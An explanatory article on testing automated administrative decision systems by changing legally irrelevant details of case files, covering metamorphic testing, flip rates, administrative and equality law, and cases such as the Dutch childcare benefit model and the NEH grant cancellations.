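# Testing whether automated administrative decisions change when legally irrelevant details of a case file change

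## What does it mean to test a decision system by changing a case file?

Public bodies use case files to decide questions of benefits, care, tax and immigration. A case file is all the material used to make a decision about a person or firm, including application forms, letters, payslips, medical reports, interview transcripts and officials' notes. The law makes some of this material relevant and excludes some of it. For example, a tenant's income is relevant to a claim for help with the rent, but their surname is not. If software helps to decide the claim, one way to test the software is to change only the surname and see whether the result changes.

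Automated systems do roughly three jobs with case files. Some score people so that officials know whom to investigate. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions issued in December 2025, describes a model that estimates how likely a request for an early benefit payment is to be fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to staff. Other systems summarise files. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, reports that the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, gave all its asylum caseworkers a tool in April 2026 that condenses interview transcripts with the language model GPT-4o. A third kind of system recommends or makes decisions. In Australia, Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* reports that The Guardian saw an internal briefing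 in December 2025 which suggested that computers would generate disabled people's support plans and that staff could not amend them. The agency responsible says publicly that trained staff will approve every plan.

These jobs overlap in practice. Immigration judges in Britain may use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise evidence and to fill decision templates with the disputed issues, but their instructions forbid using it for analysis, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* (2026). A tool that doesn't make the decision can still influence it. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the official deciding an asylum claim reads the summary, while the claimant never sees it and so cannot correct it. The fraud model has a milder effect. DWP told a parliamentary committee that the median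 delay is one day longer for requests that the model flags and staff then approve than for requests that go through automatically, and that staff rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years.

### The oracle problem

The obvious way to check whether a decision system gets its cases right is to take a set of files, work out the correct result for each, and compare it with the system's result. Software engineers call whatever supplies or checks the correct result a test oracle. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) defines a test oracle as a mechanism for verifying a system's output on a specific set of inputs. The oracle problem is that very often no such mechanism exists, or none is practical to use at scale.

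To check a summary of an asylum interview, an expert has to read the whole transcript, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Open Rights Group found that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. Illingworth reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed, whereas the earlier pilot had found fault with 9%.

Only an investigation can establish whether a fraud score was right. DWP partly checks its model by sending staff a random control group along with the flagged requests, and it concludes that the model is around three times as effective as random selection at finding risky requests. That average does not show whether any particular claimant's score was right, and it would still hold if the model had raised the scores of a few hundred people because of their names.

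With decisions proper, the law may also leave an official some discretion, so that more than one outcome is lawful. Even where there is a single right answer, it can be expensive to find. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) observe that establishing the correct outcome for one taxpayer takes accounting and legal expertise, and they judge an oracle that supplies such answers impractically expensive.

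A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still know something about it. Someone who could not say what a tenant is owed may be quite certain that two tenants whose files differ only in the surname are owed the same. Testers call this knowledge a partial oracle. It can reveal an error without revealing the correct result.

### Metamorphic testing

The method built on this idea comes from *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, three computer scientists in Melbourne and Hong Kong. They noted that when a test reveals no error, testers usually file it away and learn nothing more from it. They proposed using each such test to create another. The tester derives a new input from the original input and its apparently correct output, then checks whether the new output has the expected relation to the old one.

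The report's clearest example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can tell by inspection whether the returned route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from *c* to *a* must equal the shortest distance from *a* to *c*, so the tester can run the query in reverse and compare the results. In the report, a program with a planted fault gives a distance of 34 for one journey. The tester exposes the fault by reversing the journey and running its two halves separately, without knowing the true distance.

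Another example in the report is closer to the handling of documents. A program solves a system of linear equations, and the tester swaps two of the equations, each with its own right-hand side. The order of the equations does not affect their solution, so the program's answer must stay the same. After the swap, a faulty program may well start its elimination from a different number and produce a different answer.

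A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a system's output should change, if at all, when its input changes in a given way. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues give the example of a search engine, which should return fewer results when the user adds a keyword. For taxes, they consider the rule that if two taxpayers differ only in age, the older should receive at least as large a return. An invariance test uses the simplest relation, in which the output should stay the same when the input changes.

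The reversed journey also shows how the method can go wrong. In a network with one-way streets, the distance from *c* to *a* may differ from the distance back, so a tester who reversed the query could wrongly report a fault in the program. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict that test to two-way networks and stress that the tester needs to know the problem's domain. For case files, that domain is law. Whether a surname is relevant to a rent claim is a legal question that testers cannot answer by examining the software. In the network test, only the distances have to match, because two different routes may be equally short. Similarly, two decision letters may be worded differently without any failure, provided that the award is the same.

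Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues argue that because American tax law follows precedent, similar cases must receive similar rulings, and so one can judge the software by comparing similar taxpayers. This somewhat oversimplifies the law, because precedent binds courts to earlier rulings on points of law, which is different from a duty to treat two applicants alike. But the comparison needs only the premise that the governing rules give no weight to the feature in which the two files differ. If that premise holds, a difference in outcome needs some other explanation.

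In the original method, Chen and colleagues choose each new test by asking which errors a program of that type is likely to contain. For example, a tester who suspects that the surname affects the decision changes the surname in the case file. Errors that nobody suspected therefore remain undetected.

### A housing benefit file

In an invented example, Helen Marsh claims housing benefit, a British payment towards rent. (According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, DWP already has a tool that generates a risk score for every housing benefit recipient.) Her file holds an application form, three monthly payslips, a tenancy agreement, and a letter explaining that her employer has cut her hours.

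The tester copies the file and changes the name Helen Marsh to Amina Yusuf on the form, each payslip, the tenancy agreement and the signature under the letter. If the tester forgot the payslips, the second file would contain proof of somebody else's earnings, and a careful official would be right to query it. Wages, rent, dates and the cut in hours stay the same. The tester now has an altered pair, meaning two versions of one file that differ only in an attribute meant to be irrelevant. The tester runs both through the same version of the system with the same settings.

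Suppose the system recommends £95 a week for Marsh but recommends holding Yusuf's claim for further checks. The system has failed the test, because the two files differ only in legally irrelevant details and should have received the same recommendation. The tester can report this without calculating the award or deciding whether the checks were warranted.

If the system recommends £95 for both women, the test passes. But the system may have ignored the letter about the shorter hours, in which case it has underpaid both women by the same amount and the test cannot detect the error. Chen and colleagues note the same asymmetry in program checkers, an older technique in which a second program verifies the output of the first. A checker's rejection shows that an output is wrong, but its acceptance does not guarantee that the output is right.

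The tester compares different outputs depending on what the system does. If it scores claims for fraud, suppose a claim scores 0.48 under the name Marsh and 0.52 under the name Yusuf. With a referral threshold of 0.50, the Yusuf claim goes to an investigator and the Marsh claim does not. With a threshold of 0.60, neither does, and a tester who recorded only referrals would see a pass, even though changing the name still moved the score by 0.04. It is therefore worth recording the raw scores if the agency can access them.

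Summaries are harder to test because a language model will seldom produce the same text for both files. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) measure how similar the two responses are in meaning and count a pass when the similarity reaches a preset threshold. This makes the test workable, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. Two summaries of the housing file could agree in nearly every sentence while one left out the cut in hours, which might cost the applicant money. For administrative purposes, it seems safer to list the legally relevant facts and check that each appears in both summaries.

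### The invariance condition and the flip rate

Write $f$ for the system, $x$ for the original file and $x'$ for the altered one. The invariance condition is

$$f(x) = f(x')$$

Parziale and colleagues define a fair model as one for which this equation holds for every pair of inputs that are identical except in the sensitive attribute. "Every" is a strong word here. No tester can run every pair of files that might ever reach an agency, so what an actual test yields is a count over a sample. The usual summary of that count is the flip rate, the share of altered pairs in which the decision changes. For $n$ pairs,

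$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')}{n}$$

If the tester prepares two versions of each of 200 housing benefit files, and the decision differs in 6 pairs, the flip rate is 6/200, or 3%.

It is easy to read too much into the 3% rate. The rate would be the same whether all six flips went against the applicant with the new name or three went each way. Some language models also return different answers when they receive the same file twice, so a few of the six flips might have occurred without the name change, and the rate does not separate those from flips the new name caused.

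A name is only one of the things a tester can alter. Four kinds of change matter most for case files:

- Identity: the name, or another detail that marks the applicant's sex, origin or nationality.
- Place: the street or postcode. In housing benefit this needs care, since the rent that the scheme will cover can depend on the area.
- Wording: the letter about the cut in hours, rewritten in clumsier or more polished English with the same facts in it.
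- Document order: the tenancy agreement before the payslips instead of after them, much like the swapped equations of 1998.

Whether the law really excludes the detail in question is something the tester has to settle for each kind of decision before running anything.

### What a pass is worth

Agencies already give assurances that such tests might support. The IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, asked whether the model for early benefit payments uses nationality or ethnic origin. After DWP showed it classified material, the watchdog said it was assured that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. As worded, this assurance covers the model's inputs, not whether its output changes when two claimants differ only in nationality. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*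 (November 2026), said that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The two statements could both be true, even of the same tool, because a model with no field for nationality can still flag foreign claimants more often if it gives weight to other details that are more common among them.

Suppose DWP ran 200 pairs of case files through its model, changing only the nationality within each pair, and the decision never changed. It could say that nationality made no difference on those 200 pairs with that version of the model. It would presumably like to say more, such as that the model takes no account of nationality, or even that it decides only on the grounds laid down in the statute. Those claims go further than the test, because any of the details the tester left alone might carry the same information as nationality, and there are far too many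 possible combinations of details to try.

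## Which attributes does the law exclude, and what would a test prove in law?

A tester who swaps the name in a claimant's file assumes that the name is legally irrelevant. Defending that assumption requires administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. It distinguishes between factors an official must consider, may consider, and must not consider. Lord Justice Simon Brown set out this division in 1995 in *R v Somerset County Council, ex parte Fewings*, an English case about a council's ban on stag hunting on its land.

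### Required, permitted and excluded considerations

The leading English case is *Wednesbury* (1947), in which a cinema company challenged a council's ban on children at Sunday showings. Lord Greene held that officials must have regard to the matters that the statute makes relevant "expressly or by implication". Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains in *AI and Public Law* that an official can act unlawfully by ignoring such a matter or by taking into account a clearly impermissible one. Williams (2021) points out in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that *Wednesbury* itself used red hair as an example of an impermissible ground. No British equality statute mentions hair colour, so the excluded attributes go well beyond familiar ones such as race and sex.

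In the United States, the usual starting point is *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision against a regulator that had dropped a rule requiring automatic seatbelts or airbags in new cars. The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) quotes a passage from the judgment under which an agency's rule will normally fail if the agency "relied on factors which Congress has not intended it to consider" or completely overlooked an important aspect of the problem. The case concerned a general rule, but courts apply the same requirement of reasoned decision-making when agencies decide individual cases.

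In judicial review, courts check whether official decisions are lawful. Australia's 1977 legislation on judicial review allows people to challenge a decision because the decision-maker took an irrelevant consideration into account. Few statutes list which considerations are irrelevant. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), the High Court held that judges must then work this out from the statute's subject matter, scope and purpose. Justice Mason added that a court need not set aside a decision because the decision-maker failed to consider a factor so minor that it could not have affected the result.

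Only the excluded considerations support an invariance test. If officials must not consider a fact, changing it should not change the decision. If they must consider it, a tester can't conclude that changing it should change the decision, because English law normally leaves the weight of a relevant factor to the decision-maker. An official may read a doctor's letter carefully, find it unpersuasive, and refuse the claim as they would have without it. If officials may consider a fact but don't have to, neither a changed decision nor an unchanged one shows a fault.

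An authority's own policy can narrow that last freedom. Sales notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes recognised a right to have an application decided under the authority's adopted policy. A factor that the statute permits but the policy omits may then be excluded in practice, at least until the authority changes the policy or finds a good reason to depart from it.

The output of a computer system is one of the things an official takes into account, and the same rules apply to it. Sales describes two possible errors. An official who follows the system's prompt and looks no further may neglect facts that the statute makes relevant. An official who uses an output for a decision it was never meant to support may be relying on an irrelevant consideration. For example, an official might treat a fraud score built to select claims for checking as evidence that the claimant was not entitled to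 the money.

### What equality law adds

Equality law also excludes certain attributes, even where the statute that creates a benefit does not mention them. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex, and bars public bodies from discriminating on most of these grounds when they exercise their functions. However, officials may treat age groups differently if they can justify it as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, and in immigration work they may discriminate by nationality where legislation or a minister authorises it.

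Equality law and a particular statute can exclude different attributes, as a recent American case shows. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal fund for scholarship and culture. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had given ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal judge ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them (McMahon, 2026).

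McMahon found hundreds of instances in which ChatGPT had classified a grant solely because the project involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. One project was a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans. Under the Constitution, a government that classifies by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The test for classifications by sex is somewhat easier to meet.

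But the NEH's statute authorised support for work on minority and tribal cultures, and it required the agency's head to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. In McMahon's words, "Congress made those considerations directly relevant; DOGE treated them as disqualifying." A tester with a standard list of protected traits would have expected any mention of them to make no difference. Under this statute, some of those traits could properly count in a project's favour, and the fault lay in counting them against it.

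### Why there is no universal list

No single list of irrelevant details can therefore be used to test every public system. Williams uses money as an example. In *Barry* (1997), the House of Lords allowed a council to consider its own resources when assessing a disabled man's need for help at home. A year later, in *Tandy*, the same court refused to let another council consider its resources when deciding what education was suitable for a sick child. Williams comments that it isn't immediately obvious when cost counts or why, and doubts that law this unclear about such a familiar factor is ready for machine learning.

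The details in the table below each matter to one public decision and not to another.

| Detail in the file | Where it is relevant | Where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | The Housing Benefit Regulations 2006 cap the rent that a private tenant can claim for, by area | The Universal Credit Regulations 2013 set one standard allowance for the whole of Great Britain |
| Nationality | Britain's Immigration Rules require nationals of listed countries to get a visa before visiting | The Dutch data protection authority ruled it out as a risk indicator for childcare benefit claims |
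| Age | The Universal Credit Regulations 2013 give single claimants under 25 a lower allowance | The Income Tax Act 2007 gives the same basic personal allowance at any age |
| Savings | The Universal Credit Regulations 2013 bar claimants with more than £16,000 | The Welfare Reform Act 2012 created a disability benefit, Personal Independence Payment, with no means test |
| Knowledge of English | The British Nationality Act 1981 normally requires it for naturalisation | The Housing Benefit Regulations 2006 do not make it a condition of an award |
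| Cost to the council | *Barry* allowed it in assessing a need for home care | *Tandy* excluded it in deciding what education suits a sick child |

A single detail can also be partly relevant. A postcode helps an agency match an applicant to an address, but the neighbourhood's wealth has no bearing on who the applicant is. In Britain, a foreign claimant's immigration status can decide whether they may claim benefits, so a tester who changes the claimant's nationality has to keep their right to live in the country and claim support the same. Otherwise the decision may change because the law requires it.

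### Deriving a relation from a statute

Housing benefit is a convenient example because the regulations are close to a formula. Leaving out deductions for other adults in the home, the weekly award is

$$A = R - 0.65 \times (I - P)$$

where $R$ is the eligible rent, $I$ is the household's income as the regulations count it, and $P$ is the amount they allow for its basic needs. The formula applies when $I$ is above $P$ and the result is above zero. Suppose that Helen Marsh, the invented tenant whose file the tester copied, has an eligible rent of £160 and an income £100 above the allowance. Her award is £160 minus £65, or £95.

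The tester first lists every fact on which the award depends, including those that determine $R$, $I$ and $P$. The surname isn't among them, so the award must stay at £95 when Marsh becomes Yusuf. A different street affects the award only through the rent cap. If the rent and the cap stay the same, the award must too, but in an area with a cap of £150 it falls to £85. Raising the income by £10 should lower the award by £6.50, to £88.50. This last check is a sensitivity test, in which the tester changes a legally relevant fact to see whether the decision changes as the law requires.

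More generally, write $r$ for the facts on which the law allows a decision to depend and $e$ for everything it excludes. The relation for an altered pair is then

$$f(r, e) = f(r, e')$$

Deciding what goes into $r$ is the difficult legal work. When a rule is this exact, a tester could simply calculate the correct award. The relations become useful when a language model must find the income in payslips and letters, or when the system scores the claim for fraud and no formula gives the right score.

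Other statutes support only a directional test, which checks that a change in the facts does not move the decision the wrong way. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) describes an algorithm that Arkansas commissioned in 2016 to assess how much care disabled people needed. It cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". If a programme exists to meet care needs, losing a foot should not by itself reduce the care. A tester could have written that down as a metamorphic relation before the system went live, to check for an error that swapping names would not reveal.

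The NEH statute also supports a directional relation. If NEH managers must give particular regard to underrepresented scholars, then adding to an otherwise identical application the fact that the applicant is one should not lower the application's chances. The statute does not specify how much this fact should raise them, so the tester cannot require a particular increase.

### When the statute is silent or disputed

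Many details appear in neither the statute nor equality law, so a court has to ask what the power is for. Sales notes that Parliament will seldom have had automated systems in mind when it chose the factors. Judges may therefore have to ask why Parliament included a factor. If it wanted consistent outcomes, software may raise no particular problem, but if it was concerned with fairness or dignity, the software may be unable to represent adequately what the official was supposed to consider.

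Machine learning makes the law's silence harder to interpret, because it can find a use for almost any detail. Williams imagines a public decision in which a person's vote in the Brexit referendum somehow mattered. Marketing research had found that HP Sauce was the favourite brand of Leave voters, so a system might use purchases of the sauce to predict the vote, perhaps more accurately than a human could. But buying the sauce is not a reason to decide the case either way, and Williams thinks relying on it would seem impermissible from a human point of view. The present law of relevance does not settle whether a system may rely on such a detail.

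Judges also disagree about individual factors. In the stag hunting case, they differed over whether councillors could give weight to their belief that hunting was cruel. In another dispute, campaigners challenged a Home Office tool that sorted visa applications by risk, for relying on a list of suspect nationalities. Nationality can lawfully count in immigration, so the argument was about this particular use of it. The Home Office dropped the tool in 2020, before any court had ruled.

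A tester in this position can still change the detail and record what happens, but reporting the result as a pass or a failure would be misleading. A more useful record would give the legal reading the test relies on, who supplied it, and what would follow if a court disagreed. Where the law is merely uncertain, a changed decision may be an agency's first sign that it needs legal advice, because nobody there knew that the system gave the detail any weight.

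### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax administration ran a risk model over applications for childcare benefit and sent those with high scores to staff for checking. One of the model's indicators was itself an excluded attribute, whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax administration did not need the data for that purpose. It had also unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and used nationality in its search for organised fraud. In December 2021 the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million. The model was part of a wider scandal in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay large sums. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

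Nationality had some connection to the benefit, since a foreign parent needed lawful residence to qualify. But the legal condition was residence, which many foreigners meet, so the appropriate pair of case files would differ only in nationality and keep the right of residence the same.

In this case, anyone who read the model's list of inputs could have found the problem without running the model. A test would also have measured how much difference the field made, and to which applicants. Assurances like the one the IMA gave about Britain's advances model have some value, because an agency that can truthfully report no nationality field has at least avoided the Dutch administration's most obvious error.

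### Bostock and the "but for" test

The US Supreme Court came close to describing an altered pair in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), when it decided whether a federal ban on dismissing people "because of" sex protected gay and transgender employees. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, said the test of causation was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". He imagined a man and a woman, both attracted to men and otherwise alike in every respect. If their employer dismissed only the man for that attraction, his sex was a cause of the dismissal, because he would have kept his job had he been a woman.

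The opinion also held that an event can have several such causes, so sex did not have to be the only reason for the dismissal, or even the main one. Applied to a benefit claim, this would answer a common reply to a failed test, that the decision was really based on a missing payslip. The payslip may have been one cause, but if its absence did not count against the same claim under another name, the name made a difference as well.

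English discrimination law has a similar case, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). A married couple, both 61, visited a council swimming pool that gave free entry to people of pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so only the husband had to pay. The House of Lords found discrimination because he would have been treated the same as his wife but for his sex. The council had meant only to help pensioners, but its motive did not matter.

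However, *Bostock* interprets an employment statute and does not make the "but for" test a general rule for reviewing agencies. That test also misses some uses of an excluded attribute. Suppose Amina Yusuf's income is too high for any award. The system refuses her claim under either name, so the decision does not flip, although the name might have sent her claim for further checks if her income had been lower. The name is not a "but for" cause of this refusal, because her income was a sufficient lawful ground.

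In English judicial review, taking an irrelevant factor into account can make a decision unlawful, but since 2015 courts must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different. If the decision flips when only that factor is changed, the claimant can use the result to answer the agency's argument that the factor made no difference. The result is most useful when the tester has altered the claimant's own file, since an invented file may differ from the real one in ways that affect the decision.

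### Whose decision flipped, and for what reasons

A change in a system's output does not by itself show that the agency's decision would have changed. In the NEH case, the government argued that ChatGPT had only helped explain how grants related to diversity. McMahon rejected this, finding that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. The government could not produce one example of a DOGE employee reviewing ChatGPT's rationale, disagreeing with it and keeping the grant. The court therefore treated the classifications as the government's own for constitutional purposes.

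The reasoning depends heavily on that record. If officials often overrule a tool, a flipped recommendation is much weaker evidence about the final decision, and the tester would need evidence of how often officials follow the tool. A changed summary is even further removed from the decision, because someone has to show that the missing or altered sentence affected the reader.

Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, observes that evidence as clear as the exchange with ChatGPT is extremely rare in constitutional litigation. Officials usually don't record that they cut a project's funding because it was about Black history. The court could also see that the government had kept grants on German and British philosophers and had apparently cancelled every grant concerning Indigenous Americans, but those projects differed in many ways besides their subjects. Testing pairs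 of files that differ only in subject would remove that difficulty, and it wouldn't depend on an official having recorded the reason in a spreadsheet.

Courts reviewing agencies usually begin with the reasons the agency gave, but this approach is limited because English law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Sales explains that such a duty may come from a statute, from the judicial character of a decision, or from fairness in the circumstances. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords required a minister setting a prisoner's minimum term to reveal how "his mind is working". Judges are wary of reasons first given after a decision is challenged. Sales thinks they may have to be somewhat more accommodating with automated systems, which may not be able to produce an explanation immediately, but should scrutinize explanations from an official who can't say why the system reached its result.

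A model that produces a rationale on request may not have used that rationale to reach its answer, as an essay in The Regulatory Review notes. The essay compares this to pretext, where an official offers a respectable reason in place of the real one.

Altered pairs can expose such a mismatch. Suppose the system holds Yusuf's claim, explaining that her employer's letter needs verification, but accepts the identical letter from Marsh. The explanation may be true, but it can't account for why the system treated the two claims differently. In American law, the different outcomes would be evidence that the agency had relied on a factor Congress did not intend it to consider, whatever reason it gave Yusuf.

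### How the doctrines apply to machine learning

When Jennifer Cobbe published *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019), it was unclear how English administrative law would apply to machine learning. Six years later, Sales still expected courts to work out much of this case by case. American scholars are more sharply divided. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes one group that thinks opaque models threaten accountability, another that thinks these fears are overblown, and a third that expects agencies will often satisfy existing law but would like the law to change.

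Cary Coglianese and David Lehr belong to the more relaxed group. They argue that courts have never demanded to look inside an administrator's mind, so it should be enough for an agency to show that it designed the model sensibly, trained it on suitable data and tested its accuracy. Courts also tend to defer to agencies on highly technical questions.

*Machine Rulemaking* replies that a carefully designed model can still produce arbitrary results. Suppose a statute requires an agency to consider three factors, and the agency appears to comply by training its model on data about all three. The model may still put 99.99% of its weight on two of them, or rely on a prohibited fourth factor that it has inferred from the data. The note concludes that no one can know which inputs matter to a decision. The Regulatory Review agrees, and adds that agencies often buy models whose training data they cannot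 inspect.

This goes too far, at least for a system that the agency can run repeatedly. The agency has good reason to suspect that the model does not use the third factor if changing it never affects the result across varied files. If changing a prohibited factor does affect the result, the agency has learned something that no description of the training data would have revealed. But it can't prove from a few such experiments that the model uses no prohibited factor.

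The note also illustrates the limit with a disability claims model that begins to delay only the claims of people called Daniel. A human official would notice that something had gone wrong, the note argues, because people understand what names are and what disability benefits are for. The model has no such check. A tester who tried the name Daniel would find the fault at once, but few testers would think to try it. The note proposes that agencies publish annual statistics about their models' decisions and that courts hear challenges to the models' continued use. Those statistics might reveal the delays to Daniels' claims, and a name test could then establish whether the name was the cause.

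All this assumes that American courts keep the *State Farm* doctrine. Pierce hopes they will, but warns that the Supreme Court could weaken it, because the Administrative Procedure Act contains little about reasoned decisions. In a 1935 case, the Court upheld an agency's action merely because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. Under that approach, what the system relied on would hardly matter, so a flip would be much weaker evidence of arbitrariness. Claims under the Constitution or discrimination statutes would remain.

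In English law, a flip may be more useful for making the agency answer questions than for proving illegality. Claimants in judicial review rarely get to inspect an agency's system, and they normally have at most three months to bring a case. Sales suggests in a lecture that where there are signs of a systemic problem, courts could shift the burden to the agency to explain how its system works. The proposal is not binding, but a set of unexplained flips would seem to be the kind of sign Sales has in mind.

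The law sets no percentage at which a flip rate becomes unlawful. In a 2021 case that Sales discusses, the Supreme Court held that anyone challenging a policy as a whole must show either that nobody could operate it lawfully or that it would lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. The Court was reluctant to have judges conduct statistical exercises to decide how much risk of unfairness is acceptable. A tester who reports a 3% flip rate should therefore expect questions about which decisions changed and what happened to the people concerned.

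### Duties to test

Public bodies may have to check their systems for bias even if nobody has shown that the systems are biased. The Equality Act's public sector equality duty requires these bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The main English case is *Bridges* (2020), in which Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal held that the force had not done all it reasonably could to meet the duty.

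Williams recounts that a police officer reviewed 290 alerts from the system and saw no sign of bias. Of the 188 alerts for men, 64 (34%) were correct, compared with 18 of the 102 alerts for women (18%). This gap does not establish that the software was worse with women's faces, because the number of correct matches also depends on who walks past the camera and who is on the watchlist. Two women with unusually generic faces also accounted for a number of the false alerts. A more basic weakness is that the officer's figures left out everyone who had passed the camera without triggering an alert, because the force had deleted their data to protect their privacy.

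The supplier gave evidence that it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities, but it withheld further details as commercially sensitive. The Court accepted that there were good reasons for the deletion and the secrecy, but held that the police still had a duty, which they could not delegate, to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable racial or sexual bias. It found that the police had not checked this properly, but did not find that the software had such a bias.

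*Bridges* gives agencies a legal reason to run invariance tests, which require access to the system but not to the supplier's training data. Such tests may not be enough, since the Court thought that confirming whether a facial recognition system was biased would require, at a minimum, statistics about the people in its database. Williams proposes that a regulator inspect confidential data and certify systems, so that agencies need not rely on a supplier's word. Sales suggests that officials' general duty to make reasonable inquiries before they decide might also include examining the risk of bias in a system they choose to use.

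The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific. It classes as high-risk many of the systems that authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits or to examine asylum and visa applications. Developers must test these systems before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, and must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act does not require tests with altered pairs or set a maximum flip rate. A tool that does only preparatory work may be exempt from the high-risk rules, unless it profiles people. The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses.

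Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, covers systems that make or support administrative decisions in federal departments. Before launching one, a department must have a process for testing its data and model for unintended biases and for other factors that may unfairly affect the outcome. Because this duty extends to "other factors", it can reasonably cover an applicant's postcode or clumsy English as well as the traits that discrimination law protects. The department must also monitor the results after launch. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave existing systems until 24 June 2026 to meet the new requirements.

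## How is an altered case file made without changing the legal facts?

A tester has to change the attribute the law excludes without changing anything the law makes relevant. This is hard because much of a case file is prose, and the attribute can appear in several places. Helen Marsh's sex, for example, shows in her first name and title, and perhaps also in a landlord's note that "she always pays on time". The file contradicts itself if the tester misses one of these places. But if the tester changes too much, the law may require a different result, and a changed decision would not show that the system relied on the excluded attribute.

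### What a changed name signals

A name can signal several things about a person. Replacing Helen Marsh with Amina Yusuf changes the claimant's apparent ethnic origin and probably her apparent religion. It may also change her apparent age, because Helen was a popular name for British girls in the 1960s and is much rarer among those born since 2000. Other names suggest social class. If the recommendation changes, the tester can attribute the change to the name, but not yet to the claimant's apparent ethnic origin.

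Using many names keeps any single odd name from having much influence on the average. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of job applicants' résumés with 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. It also gave men and women of the same racial group the same surname. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) changed the recorded sex of hospital emergency patients and drew each new first name from a list for the same race, so that the swap did not also change the patient's apparent race.

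A tester can also state the attribute outright. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment that presented each medical case under eight identities. In one condition the case stated the patient's race and sex, and in another only the name conveyed them. A stated attribute is unambiguous, but a housing claim will seldom mention the claimant's race, so a name is closer to what a working system would receive.

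Young and Matthews tried to separate the effect of a patient's name from that of the patient's stated sex. They asked language models to rate how urgently each patient needed care, and counted how often a swap put the woman in a less urgent category than the man, or the reverse. When they changed only the stated sex and kept the name, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 1.57 times as often as the man. For Gemini-3-Flash the ratio was 1.00, and it rated women as less urgent more often only when the name and sex changed together. But changing only the sex made the files less plausible, producing patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

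### Editing every mention

In the emergency cases, the name, age and sex were all in one line of a template, so they were easy to edit. Ordinary documents must first be searched for such details. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) describes finding the "trigger sentences" that contain the attribute in real court documents and changing as little of the text as possible.

The simplest editing tool is a list of word pairs. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes one that swaps pairs such as "woman" and "man", "mother" and "father", and "Ms." and "Mr." Because "her" can become either "him" or "his", the tool uses the surrounding words to determine which is correct. Running the tool twice restores the original text, and testers could use the same check on case files.

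The tool's designers built it to edit a model's answers during training, and some of its rules would cause problems in a case file. It leaves quotations alone, so the landlord's quoted remark about "she" would stay in a file that was now about a man. It also doesn't change names, and it swaps the sex of everyone in the text, not just the applicant.

Suppose a care file describes Mr Jones, who lives with his wife and whose daughter visits every day. If the tester swaps everyone's sex, Mrs Jones lives with her husband and her son visits. A system that predicts more unpaid care from daughters than from sons may respond to the change in the child's sex. If the tester swaps only Mr Jones's sex, Mrs Jones lives with her wife, and the two files also differ in apparent sexual orientation. Neither edit isolates the applicant's sex. The tester can run both and see whether they give the same result,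 or choose files that mention no relatives.

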